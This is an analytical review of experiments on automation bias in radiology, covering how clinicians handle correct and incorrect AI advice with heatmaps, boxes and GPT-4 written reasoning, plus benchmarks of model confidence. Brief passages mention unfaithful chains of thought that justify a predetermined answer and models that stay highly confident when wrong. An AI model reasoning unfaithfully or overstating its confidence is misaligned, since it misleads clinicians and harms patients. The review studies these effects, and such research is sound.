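The best-known demonstration is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

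| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Since 28 suggestions were right and 12 were wrong, these rates mean that the inexperienced radiologists were correct on about 62% of cases overall and the very experienced ones on about 71%. Someone who copied every suggestion would have been correct on 70%.

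Nobody read the mammograms unaided, so some of the drop could come from harder cases, though difficulty probably doesn't explain all of a fall of 37 to 60 points. The study also doesn't test advice alone, because the interface pictured in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, includes a heatmap that readers could switch off.

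A small study of chest X-rays, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), gives a cleaner baseline. It analysed five radiologists who read the same 90 X-rays in four sessions, deciding each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They had no AI in the first session, but in another, each image was labelled "Normal" or "Abnormal", supposedly by an AI system, and the experimenter read the label aloud. On four X-rays with lung cancer that the sham system labelled normal, the radiologists' miss rate rose from 2.7% to 33.0%. On eight X-rays without cancer that it labelled abnormal, the rate of unnecessary CT recommendations rose from 51.4% to 86.0%. The advice is the obvious cause of both increases because the same radiologists read the same images each time.

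Missing marks and false marks may have different effects. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a 2026 study in which ten readers used a commercial AI product. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. On healthy mammograms with false marks, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so they recalled fewer healthy women. Each mark carried a suspicion score out of 100, and the scores in the one example shown were 35 and 10. A low score on a worrying spot may have reassured the readers.

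False marks can also mislead readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study of brain scans, found that inexperienced readers rated 63% of healthy cases as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when a false AI finding appeared on them. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without the false finding.

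A missed cancer is hard to reveal with any visual explanation, because an unmarked image looks the same whether the AI is right or has overlooked something.

### Heatmaps from a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the largest of these tests in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways) was to be the cause.

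According to The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, the participants saw two cases without AI, then six with AI predictions, then one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model, and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 231 participants to see the predictions alone and 226 to see them with heatmaps. In the table, accuracy with AI is the baseline plus the reported change.

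| Condition | Change from baseline (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 73.0% |
| Standard model, prediction alone | +2.9 | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | 77.4% |
| Biased model, prediction alone | −11.3 | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | 63.9% |

The researchers calculated that the heatmap recovered 2.3 points with the biased models, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heatmaps may have done nothing or may have recovered more than half of the damage, but they very probably didn't undo all of it. There is also no sign that they made overreliance much worse, as they would be expected to do if they mainly made advice more convincing.

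Biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than standard predictions raised it. Without heatmaps, the loss was 11.3 percentage points and the gain was 2.9. If a hospital's AI behaved like the standard model for most patients and like the biased models for the rest, it would lower average accuracy once more than about 20% of its predictions were biased (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) = 0.20). With heatmaps, the threshold would be about 33%, although the difference could be due to chance.

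The heatmaps from the biased models should have alerted clinicians to the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The researchers had trained it to predict age, then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmap for one patient highlighted the collarbones, ribs and spine, where low bone density is a sign of age, rather than the lungs. The patient didn't have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway.

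To decide from that picture to ignore the AI's answer, a clinician has to know that the colour marks what influenced the model, not where the disease is. She also has to notice that the bones are irrelevant to pneumonia and conclude, with no mention of age on the screen, that the model has responded to something other than pneumonia. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Most of this study's participants were presumably not used to reading heatmaps, and as hospital generalists they read fewer X-rays than a radiologist does.

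Even a clinician who manages every step can be misled, because maps often look odd when the AI is right. In the tests by Chapagai and colleagues, the hottest point of the convolutional network's map fell outside the radiologists' outline for more than 40% of findings. Suppose an AI is right about 80 patients in 100, and its map looks misplaced for 40% of the right answers and for every wrong one. A clinician who rejects the AI's answer whenever the map looks misplaced would then reject 32 right answers and 20 wrong ones. A map confined to the skeleton is a stronger warning than a slightly misplaced one, but she would need to have seen a lot of maps to know that.

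### Boxes, typical cases and quick agreement

Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of explanation. They recruited 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from "ChestAId", which was presented as an AI system that performed as well as experts. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two, chosen at random for each participant. Physicians could accept, modify or reject the suggested diagnosis.

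Half of the design used local explanations, which were boxes around the regions that had supposedly informed the advice. The other half used global explanations, which showed the physician a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis beside the patient's own, with a note that the system had found the two similar.

| | Box (local) | Typical case (global) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
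| Correct diagnoses when advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The difference for right advice was highly significant, but the one for wrong advice was not. When the advice was wrong, 45 of 191 answers were correct with boxes and 62 of 238 with typical cases. A rough calculation, which ignores that each physician gave more than one answer, puts the true effect of the boxes on wrong advice between a loss of 11 points and a gain of 6. Even if the loss were 11 points, the gain of 7.5 points on right advice would outweigh it for any AI that is right more than about 59% of the time.

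The results varied by X-ray. When the advice on a normal X-ray was "pneumonia", 6 of 28 physicians shown a box answered correctly, compared with 11 of 28 shown a typical case. When the advice was "lung nodule" for what was actually a rib fracture, 6 of 27 physicians shown a box answered correctly, compared with 2 of 31 shown a typical case. These numbers are too small to show which kinds of error a box helps physicians catch or makes them miss.

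Prinster and colleagues also measured "simple trust", or reliance without verification. The measure is roughly how closely the physician's final diagnosis matches the advice, divided by the seconds spent considering it. Quick agreement gives a high positive score, quick disagreement gives a large negative one, and a slow decision of either kind gives a score near zero. Simple trust was higher with boxes, by about the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong. Neither the physicians' ratings of how useful the advice was nor their confidence in their diagnoses differed significantly between the two explanations, so the effect did not show up in their self-reports.

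Prinster and colleagues conclude that boxes may reduce underreliance on right advice and increase overreliance on wrong advice. The claim about overreliance is weaker than it sounds because the measure divides percentage agreement with the advice by the seconds taken. A physician who fully accepts the advice after 25 seconds scores 4, and if she accepts it after 20 seconds she scores 5, although her diagnosis is the same. A box also takes less time to check than a second X-ray with a paragraph of text, so a quicker decision isn't necessarily less careful. Physicians shown boxes were faster when the advice was wrong, but the study doesn't establish that they were wrong more often.

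No group received advice without an explanation, so both kinds of explanation could have helped, or both could have done harm. Radiologists made all the explanations by hand. To illustrate a diagnosis they knew to be wrong, they presumably boxed the most believable spot, whereas a real model's map might have highlighted something irrelevant, such as a collarbone. The researchers acknowledge that with two wrong suggestions per physician, the study had little power to detect an effect on errors.

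In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), radiologists gave a BI-RADS score to each breast on 15 mammograms, and 8 of the 30 AI suggestions (27%) were wrong. One group saw only the suggestions. Another could also open a heatmap, and a third could open the heatmap and a chart of case attributes, such as the shape and density of a mass. The three groups did not differ significantly in their errors. Across the whole project, which also tested videos meant to change attitudes to AI, radiologists scored 78% of breasts correctly when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong.

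This test is fairly direct but weak. The 92 participants were split into seven groups of about 13, so only a large effect would have shown up. A senior radiologist drew the heatmaps here too.

The main evidence that a visual explanation can protect against wrong advice comes from Bernstein and colleagues. In the radiologists' last session, a box marked the suspicious region whenever the AI's label was "Abnormal". The radiologists missed the four cancers labelled normal 20.7% of the time in this session, compared with 33.0% when they saw labels without boxes. They recommended unnecessary CTs for the eight false alarms 80.5% of the time with boxes and 86.0% without, a difference that was not significant.

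Those four cancers had no boxes on them, because the label was "Normal", so the boxes can't have exposed the error. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same images for the fourth time. Five readers and four images gave only 20 readings in each condition, so a difference of 12 points amounts to two or three readings.

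### Radiographers who kept their diagnoses

Some clinicians hardly respond to AI advice. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 12 UK reporting radiographers, who take X-rays and have further training in writing diagnostic reports. Each diagnosed 18 examinations of arms, hands and shoulders. For each examination, they looked first at the images, then at Grad-CAM heatmaps, and finally at the AI's answer of "pathology" or "no pathology". The researchers then asked the radiographers whether the AI would have changed their minds.

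Of 216 responses, two were "yes", 35 were "maybe" and 179 were "no". When the radiographers had found an abnormality, they said the heatmap missed it entirely in 45.8% of cases and matched it fully in only 22.2%. The AI's answers did better, matching the radiographers' majority diagnosis on 26 of the 30 examinations. On one of the other four, all seven radiographers who saw the examination rejected the AI's answer, and on another, six of the seven did.

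Radiographers trusted the AI more when its heatmap agreed more with their own reading (a rank correlation of 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect match). But their trust had no measurable relationship with their willingness to change a diagnosis. Better heatmaps would probably increase the trust radiographers report, but might not change their diagnoses.

The study doesn't show that reporting radiographers are immune to overreliance, because they had committed to a diagnosis before seeing any feedback and the question about changing their minds was hypothetical. The radiographers' majority view also served as the correct answer, so the study can't show whether they were right to keep their diagnoses. In a later experiment with students and qualified radiographers, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, found that heatmaps and AI diagnoses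 together improved accuracy in general, but not when the AI was wrong.

### Persuasion, saved effort or too little information

Researchers have suggested several reasons why explanations fail to protect clinicians from wrong advice, or even make them more likely to follow it. One is persuasion, as Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues describe: a sophisticated-looking explanation can make advice seem sound merely by being present, so people follow the advice without examining it. If this effect is strong, clinicians should accept more wrong advice with an explanation than without one. They did in the trial by Senoner and colleagues, but the AI made only five errors. In Jabbour's much larger study, the difference was slightly in the opposite direction.

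Clinicians may also rely on explanations instead of checking the image carefully themselves. A radiologist with a full worklist can glance at the box, see something that might be pneumonia, and move on. The shorter times with boxes in Prinster's study are consistent with this. So are the findings of Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, whose radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where they could, but looked at the chart of attributes for more than two seconds in only 9%. They looked at the heatmap before the AI's suggestion in about half of all cases, so a wrongly placed patch could have influenced where they searched from the start.

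There is also evidence against this account. The groups in that study spent similar amounts of time on the mammograms, and Senoner's radiologists took about as long with a heatmap as without one. In the eye-tracking study reported by AuntMinnie, readers did look less at cancers the AI had missed, but fixations (pauses of the gaze) fell only from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. That drop seems too small to explain a 32-point loss of sensitivity. The readers may well have looked at the cancer, wondered about it, and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

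The remaining possibility is that the explanation contains too little information to reveal the error, as with the heatmap over the bones. If so, explanations should neither increase nor reduce wrong decisions much, as Jabbour and colleagues, Prinster and colleagues, and Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues all found. Jin and colleagues gave a similar reason for the maps' weak effect on the neurosurgeons in their study.

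This last account seems the most likely one for heatmaps and boxes. The others could also be true, because an explanation that can't expose an error could still persuade some clinicians and lead others not to check the image themselves. But most of the overreliance in these experiments comes from the advice itself, and nobody has shown convincingly that a visual explanation adds much to it. To separate the accounts, researchers could give some clinicians a plain statement of what the biased model used, such as "this score rises with the patient's age". If those clinicians then overrode the model far more often, missing information was the problem. If they kept following it, persuasion or lack of effort would be the more likely cause.

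### The cost of rejecting good advice

Underreliance gets less attention than overreliance, but it can cause more wrong diagnoses because a good AI is right far more often than it is wrong. In Senoner's trial, the AI was right on 90% of the images. Without a heatmap, radiologists made about 25 errors per 100 images by rejecting right advice and 4 by following wrong advice. With a heatmap, they made about 16 and 5, respectively. The heatmap removed roughly eight errors per 100 images overall, but it would look harmful to someone who counted only the errors from following wrong advice.

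Results were similar in the mammography study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, where radiologists were wrong 70% of the time when they disagreed with the AI's suggestion. Overall, they scored 64% of breasts correctly, while the AI's suggestions were correct for 73%. The most common way they scored a breast too high was by seeing a correct suggestion and giving a higher score.

Whether overreliance or underreliance causes more errors depends on how often the AI is wrong. In Prinster's study a quarter of the advice was wrong, and overreliance was the bigger problem. With boxes, physicians would make about 5 errors on every 75 cases with right advice and 19 on every 25 with wrong advice. At the same rates, errors on right advice would outnumber errors on wrong advice only if the AI were right more than 91% of the time. Some systems are that accurate on some tasks, so an experiment with a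 quarter or a third of the advice wrong can make overreliance look more important than it would be in a clinic. Protecting clinicians from wrong advice can also cause errors. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), withholding wrong predictions recovered some of the accuracy lost to them but increased false negatives.

Counting errors equally is a simplification, since a missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary CT scan. A more serious objection is that an AI's errors are often concentrated in certain groups of patients. A model that mistakes old age for pneumonia fails mostly on people over 80. If a heatmap led clinicians to agree with that model more often for all patients, a hospital's average accuracy could improve while its oldest patients received worse diagnoses.

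## Do written explanations from language models help radiologists?

A written explanation can name the model's supposed findings, so it could expose errors that a heatmap does not show. It could also make a wrong answer sound well reasoned. In a randomised trial with 101 radiologists, those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were more accurate than those who saw little more than its diagnosis, but they were no better at rejecting its wrong diagnoses. An earlier experiment with chest X-rays found that written explanations made no difference to overall accuracy but made people more likely to accept some kinds of wrong advice.

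### Text, heatmaps or both

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) reports the earlier experiment. Most of the 85 participants were medical students or doctors who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. The researchers wanted people who knew enough not to depend entirely on the AI but would still take its advice seriously. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each image, the AI suggested one finding, such as "pneumonia", and the participant answered that it was not present, maybe present or definitely present. The researchers chose the images so that the AI's suggestion was right for 70% of them.

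Each participant went through four conditions in random order, with 20 X-rays in each. They saw the AI's suggestion alone, with a Grad-CAM heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. They believed they were using four different AI systems, but the same network made all the suggestions. It chose the finding first and then wrote a justification in the style of the radiology reports it was trained on, so the text could not have influenced the finding.

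Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was medically correct, on a scale from 1 to 7. An explanation can be more or less accurate than the advice it supports. For example, the system might correctly suggest pneumonia but describe it in the wrong lung, or it might describe a real white patch at the base of the lung but call it pneumonia when part of the lung has collapsed.

Averaged over all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Differences appeared when the researchers divided the cases by whether the advice was right and whether the explanation was rated in the better or worse half. The percentages in the last row are calculated from the one accuracy figure and the differences that the paper reports.

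| Cases | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Accuracy with text was 6.2 points lower than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points lower than with both |
| Wrong advice with a better explanation | Participants who saw text were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than those who saw no explanation |
| Right advice with a worse explanation | Accuracy with text was 6.6 points higher than with a heatmap, and 5.7 points higher than with both |
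| Right advice with a better explanation, or wrong advice with a worse one | Accuracy was 83.6% with both, 79.1% with a heatmap, 77.3% with advice alone and 76.5% with text |

Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they saw text, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. This extra agreement could increase errors on wrong advice without lowering overall accuracy if participants also followed more of the right advice. If overall accuracy stayed exactly the same, half of the extra agreement must have been with right advice and half with wrong advice. Since 70% of the advice was right, participants would have followed 2.5 percentage points more of the right advice and 5.8 points more of the wrong advice. The second figure is close to the differences in the first row of the table.

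On these figures, the gain and the loss cancel out because the AI was right 70% of the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the same text would raise accuracy by about 1.7 points (0.90 × 2.5 − 0.10 × 5.8).

Kayser and colleagues conclude that written explanations lead to overreliance, but their evidence is weaker than it first looks. When the advice was wrong, participants did significantly worse with text than with heatmaps or with text and heatmaps combined. Compared with advice alone, the study reports more overreliance only when wrong advice came with a better explanation. Part of the gap between text and heatmaps may also come from distrust of the heatmaps, since participants estimated that the heatmap system was 17% less accurate than the text system. Some of the differences were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

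The advantage of combining text with a heatmap did survive that correction. A reader who sees both can check one against the other, and can tell that something is wrong if the text describes a patch at the left base but the heatmap highlights the right shoulder. But this advantage applies only to the cases in the last row of the table, where the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice. On the remaining cases, the combination lowered accuracy by 3.9 points (p = 0.06) and heatmaps alone lowered it by 4.9. A clinician can't limit her use of explanations to the matching cases, because she would need to know the right answer to identify them. A hospital therefore needs to know how often a system's explanations get visibly worse when its answers are wrong. If a language model writes equally good text either way, the reader can't use the quality of the text to judge whether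 the answer is right.

Participants liked the text best, although it made them no more accurate. When they ranked the four systems, text had an average position of 1.85, followed by the combination at 2.05, no explanation at 2.98 and heatmaps at 3.11. They spent 42.8 seconds per X-ray with text, compared with 36.0 seconds with the suggestion alone.

### One reasoned diagnosis or a list of five

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 101 practising radiologists from the United States, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients online in November or December 2025. The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a series of published diagnostic puzzles. Each case consisted of a short description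 and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list, and a partly correct answer counted as wrong.

The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One had no AI advice. The other three saw advice from GPT-4, which had received the same text and images with one of three instructions:

- "Diagnose the patient" produced one diagnosis with little or no explanation.
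- Asking for several diagnoses produced a list of five, starting with the most likely, with a short justification for each.
- Asking for a step-by-step explanation produced one diagnosis with a chain of thought.

The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes. The paper reports adherence separately for advice with a sound explanation and advice with a faulty one, and the table combines these figures into a range. Chain-of-thought explanations for wrong diagnoses were never sound, so the table shows a single figure there.

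| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists in the group | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% for its first answer; 80% for the whole list | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Followed right advice | 81.2–90.1% | 75.0–87.7% | 90.8–94.0% |
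| Followed wrong advice | 25.0–30.6% | 63.3–80.0% | 30.4% |

Only the chain of thought significantly improved accuracy over no AI. Radiologists who saw it were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the single diagnosis (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2), and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list (3.2 to 16.3). Despite these differences, the groups rated the advice as similarly helpful after the task.

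The poor result for the list is surprising, because doctors routinely consider several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete, which makes a radiologist less likely to think of a sixth. They cite research showing that people who use fault trees, which are diagrams of the possible causes of a failure, tend to overlook causes missing from the diagram. One of the trial's cases shows how this could happen. A 59-year-old woman had a mass in an eye that had been blind for years, and further masses in her liver and elsewhere. The diagnosis was a melanoma of the eye that had spread. GPT-4 listed metastatic carcinoma, three conditions of the eye socket and sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, but not melanoma.

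Such omissions can explain only part of the result, since the right diagnosis was on the list in 16 of the 20 cases, first in 13 and second in three. In those three cases, radiologists could have got the diagnosis right by choosing the second entry over the first, but the high adherence to wrong first answers suggests that many did not. The lists also contained reasons, although the paper contrasts the chain of thought with a list that offers no explicit reasoning for each entry. The lists averaged 209 words, compared with 189 for the chain of thought.

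High adherence to a wrong first answer does not prove the list persuaded anyone. "Metastatic carcinoma" is close to the correct diagnosis, and a radiologist might well have written it without help. The different formats also gave wrong answers for different patients. A better measure would subtract the rate at which the group without AI gave the same wrong answers from the adherence rate.

Radiologists may also have done worse with the list because its first answer was right less often, in 13 cases compared with 15 for the single diagnosis and 16 for the chain of thought. When the three formats gave advice of equal quality, radiologists with the list were right 95.8% of the time, slightly more often than those with the chain of thought. Spitzer and colleagues say that lists may work well with a more accurate model.

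### Did the reasoning expose GPT-4's errors?

Spitzer and colleagues argue that the chain of thought helps mainly because seeing the reasoning lets radiologists check for errors and better judge whether to follow the advice. LMU Klinikum (2026), the university hospital where several of them work, described the result similarly in its announcement and added that short answers can foster misplaced confidence.

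Radiologists followed wrong advice 30.4% of the time with the chain of thought, and 25.0% or 30.6% of the time with the single diagnosis, depending on whether its brief explanation was sound. The chain of thought therefore showed no clear advantage over the single diagnosis, though it did much better than the list.

The 7.2-point advantage over the single diagnosis has another source. The chain of thought was right for 80% of the patients, and radiologists followed its right advice about 92% of the time. The single diagnosis was right for 75%, and radiologists followed that right advice about 89% of the time. The share of all cases that they got right by agreeing with right advice was therefore:

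chain of thought: 0.80 × 0.924 = 0.739

single diagnosis: 0.75 × 0.889 = 0.667

The 7.2-point difference accounts for the entire reported advantage, so replacing wrong diagnoses with right ones must have contributed about equally in the two groups. Up to 4.5 of those points come from GPT-4 being right more often, and the rest from radiologists agreeing with it more often when it was right. GPT-4 was right about only one more patient out of 20, which could easily be due to chance.

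Asking a language model to reason step by step often improves its answers, and better answers would help even a radiologist who never read the reasoning. To separate this benefit from any effect of reading the reasoning, researchers could give another group of radiologists the diagnoses from the chain-of-thought run with the reasoning removed. If that group did as well as the group that saw the reasoning, a hospital could have the model reason step by step but show only its answer.

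Radiologists' responses to faulty reasoning are also evidence against the error-checking account. They followed right diagnoses 90.8% of the time when the chain of thought was sound and 94.0% of the time when it contained errors. With 23 radiologists in the group, these percentages are possible only if eight of GPT-4's 16 right diagnoses came with sound explanations and eight with faulty ones. Accepting a right diagnosis despite bad reasoning is not a mistake, and many of the radiologists may have known the answer anyway. But if they had been using the reasoning to decide whether to trust GPT-4, they should have followed its right diagnoses less often when the reasoning contained errors.

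The "Pathological Confirmation" step in GPT-4's explanation for the woman with melanoma is weak because it doesn't confirm the diagnosis. GPT-4 wrote that surgeons had removed the eye to relieve her symptoms and obtain tissue, but it gave no result from that tissue.

GPT-4 may also have seen some of the published cases in training. The researchers checked by asking it to continue shortened versions of the descriptions, and its continuations were little like the originals. GPT-4 is therefore unlikely to have memorized the wording, but it could still have learned some of the answers. If so, its steps would justify a diagnosis it already had, much like other unfaithful chains of thought that researchers have found in language models.

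The wording of the answers may also have mattered. For the woman with melanoma, the single-diagnosis text ended by describing metastatic cancer that had probably started in the eye, "possibly from a choroidal melanoma". The chain of thought named metastatic ocular melanoma in its second line, which a radiologist typing a free-text answer could copy more easily. Someone who read the single-diagnosis text and wrote only "metastatic cancer" might not have been marked correct. But counting partly correct answers as correct gave similar results, so the wording probably explains only a small part of the difference.

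### The adjusted analyses

The researchers anticipated the objection that the advice differed in quality between formats, and tried to address it in two ways. One was to keep only the cases where the diagnosis and the explanation were either correct in all three formats or incorrect in all three.

| | Accuracy on cases with equal advice quality |
|---|---|
| No AI | 77.6% |
| Single diagnosis | 89.6% |
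| List of five | 95.8% |
| Chain of thought | 94.0% |

The chain of thought had no significant advantage in this analysis. Spitzer and colleagues reasonably reply that the analysis excludes the cases where the advice made a larger difference. Judging from the percentages and group sizes, only eight cases were left. Radiologists who saw any advice were right on about nine in ten of them, so there was little room to improve. GPT-4 must also have been right about nearly all of these cases, or the radiologists could hardly have scored so high with its advice. The analysis therefore cannot test whether seeing the model's reasoning helps people catch its errors.

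Their stronger reply is a regression that uses all the cases and adjusts for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct. Compared with the single diagnosis, the chain of thought multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.66 (P = 0.016), which would raise a radiologist's chance of being right from 65% to about 75%. Compared with the list, the chain of thought multiplied the odds by about 2.8.

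This is reasonable evidence that something other than GPT-4's accuracy contributed. It does not show that readers were checking for errors, because agreeing more often with correct advice would produce the same result. The adjustment may also overstate the benefit of the chain of thought. Half of the correct diagnoses in the chain-of-thought group came with a faulty explanation, compared with only two of 15 in the single-diagnosis group. If faulty explanations were associated with lower accuracy in the other groups but did not hurt chain-of-thought readers, a regression that assumed the same effect in every group would overestimate the chain of thought's benefit.

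After the researchers controlled for the radiologists' experience, IT skills and similar characteristics, the chain of thought raised accuracy by 15.1 points compared with no AI. The paper gives its advantage over the single diagnosis as 7.0 points (P = 0.081) and over the list as 3.9 (P = 0.325), but these two figures are probably mislabelled. The paper prints the 7.0 and its confidence interval twice, with different descriptions, and an advantage of only 3.9 points over the list would mean that the list had raised accuracy by about 11 points. The figures make more sense as the gains of the single diagnosis and the list over no AI. The chain of thought's advantage over the single diagnosis would then be about 8 points, in line with the unadjusted result.

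Controlling for decision time and the length of both GPT-4's text and the radiologists' answers reduced the chain of thought's gain over no AI from 12.2 to 4.6 points, which was still significant. Its advantage over the single diagnosis shrank to 2.5 points, and the paper gives no confidence interval for it. These smaller gains are hard to interpret because the format largely determined the length of GPT-4's text. The chain of thought was three times as long as the single-diagnosis text, so a regression can barely distinguish the effect of reasoning from the effect of more words. A trial could separate these effects by giving one group a long text without reasoning, such as background information about the suggested disease.

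So the chain of thought probably made these radiologists more accurate, by giving them slightly better advice and making them more willing to accept it when it was right. Unlike the text in Kayser's experiment, it didn't make them accept more wrong advice. But the two studies differ in almost everything else, including the participants' training, the kind of image and the quality of the writing. The trial also had only four wrong diagnoses in the chain-of-thought group and five in the single-diagnosis group, too few to show how either format affects errors in general.

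### When the rationale is good and the answer is wrong

In a later experiment, Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital tested whether the quality of a written rationale changes how readers use it. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* covers the study, published in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-ray, CT, MRI or PET scans by choosing from a set of possible diagnoses. They read the cases first without help and then with one of two models assigned at random, according to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*.

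GPT-5 was right in 76% of cases and GPT-4o in 27%. GPT-5 is the newer model, but its task was also easier because it used a radiologist's written description of the images, while GPT-4o had to interpret the images itself. The gap therefore can't be attributed to either the model or the description alone. Using GPT-5 this way in a clinic would require a radiologist to find and describe the abnormality before the model could help with the diagnosis.

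When the rationale was better, readers were less likely to reject right suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept wrong ones (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, the patient had a solitary fibrous tumour in the chest wall. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, with a rationale that scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted the suggestion. In another case, three of five readers had the wrong diagnosis until the model correctly suggested mucormycosis, a fungal infection, with a rationale that scored 5. All five then gave the right diagnosis.

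Odds ratios are easier to judge when applied to baseline rates, which are invented here. If readers rejected 20% of right suggestions and accepted 40% of wrong ones, an odds ratio of 0.79 would lower the rejection rate to 16.5%, and one of 1.71 would raise the acceptance rate to 53.3%. Better-written rationales would then raise accuracy by 3.5 percentage points when the model was right and lower it by 13.3 points when the model was wrong. By the break-even rule for explanations that raise agreement, they would improve overall accuracy only if the model were right more than 79% of the time. At these rates, they would slightly harm accuracy with GPT-5 and seriously harm it with GPT-4o.

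The study doesn't prove that the writing itself persuaded anyone, because the researchers didn't assign good and bad rationales at random. Some wrong diagnoses fit the images well, so they are easy to argue for, and a reader might accept them without any argument. To isolate the effect of the rationale, researchers would need to show some readers a strong rationale and others a weak one for the same wrong diagnosis. No group saw the AI's suggestions without a rationale, so the study compares better explanations with worse ones and not with AI advice alone.

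The direction of the effect is consistent with Kayser's finding that medically accurate text made people more likely to accept wrong advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia DBMI, also reports the effect among laypeople using a dermatology tool. Expertise partly protected the Korean readers against wrong suggestions.

### Would current models change the result?

GPT-4 was already old when Spitzer and colleagues ran their trial. Newer models are more accurate and probably write more convincing explanations. By the break-even rule, any explanation that makes radiologists agree with the model more often is more useful on average when the model is more accurate.

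Language models have quickly become more accurate on difficult scans. In September 2025, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) introduced the first version of a test from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, made up of complex cases chosen to separate novices from experts. Board-certified radiologists got 83% right, and the best model got about 30%. In November, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that the Google model scored 51%, compared with 45% for trainees.

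The second version, RadLE 2.0, also measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports the July 2026 results for 16 models on 200 cases. Each model had to rate its confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". A high-confidence answer earned full points if it was right and lost the same number if it was wrong, while "I don't know" scored zero. The panel of radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

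Gemini 3 Pro was nearly as accurate as the radiologists, so the larger gap on the main score must come mostly from confident mistakes. If a confident right answer earns 10 points and a confident wrong answer loses 10, a model that answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 130 right scores 1,300 − 700 = 600. Answering "I don't know" on half of its 70 errors, for zero points each, would raise its score to 950. The test's developers say that several models would have scored much higher if they had answered "I don't know" more often. The problem was worst among open-weight models, which anyone can download, and models built for medicine. These models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with high confidence.

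RadLE tests models without a clinician, so it can't show how radiologists would respond to their explanations. Its cases are also harder than ordinary work, so a model's accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy on routine cases. But the results are relevant to error checking, because if a model expresses the same confidence in its right and wrong answers, a doctor can't use that confidence to decide when to look again, as they might with a colleague's hesitation.

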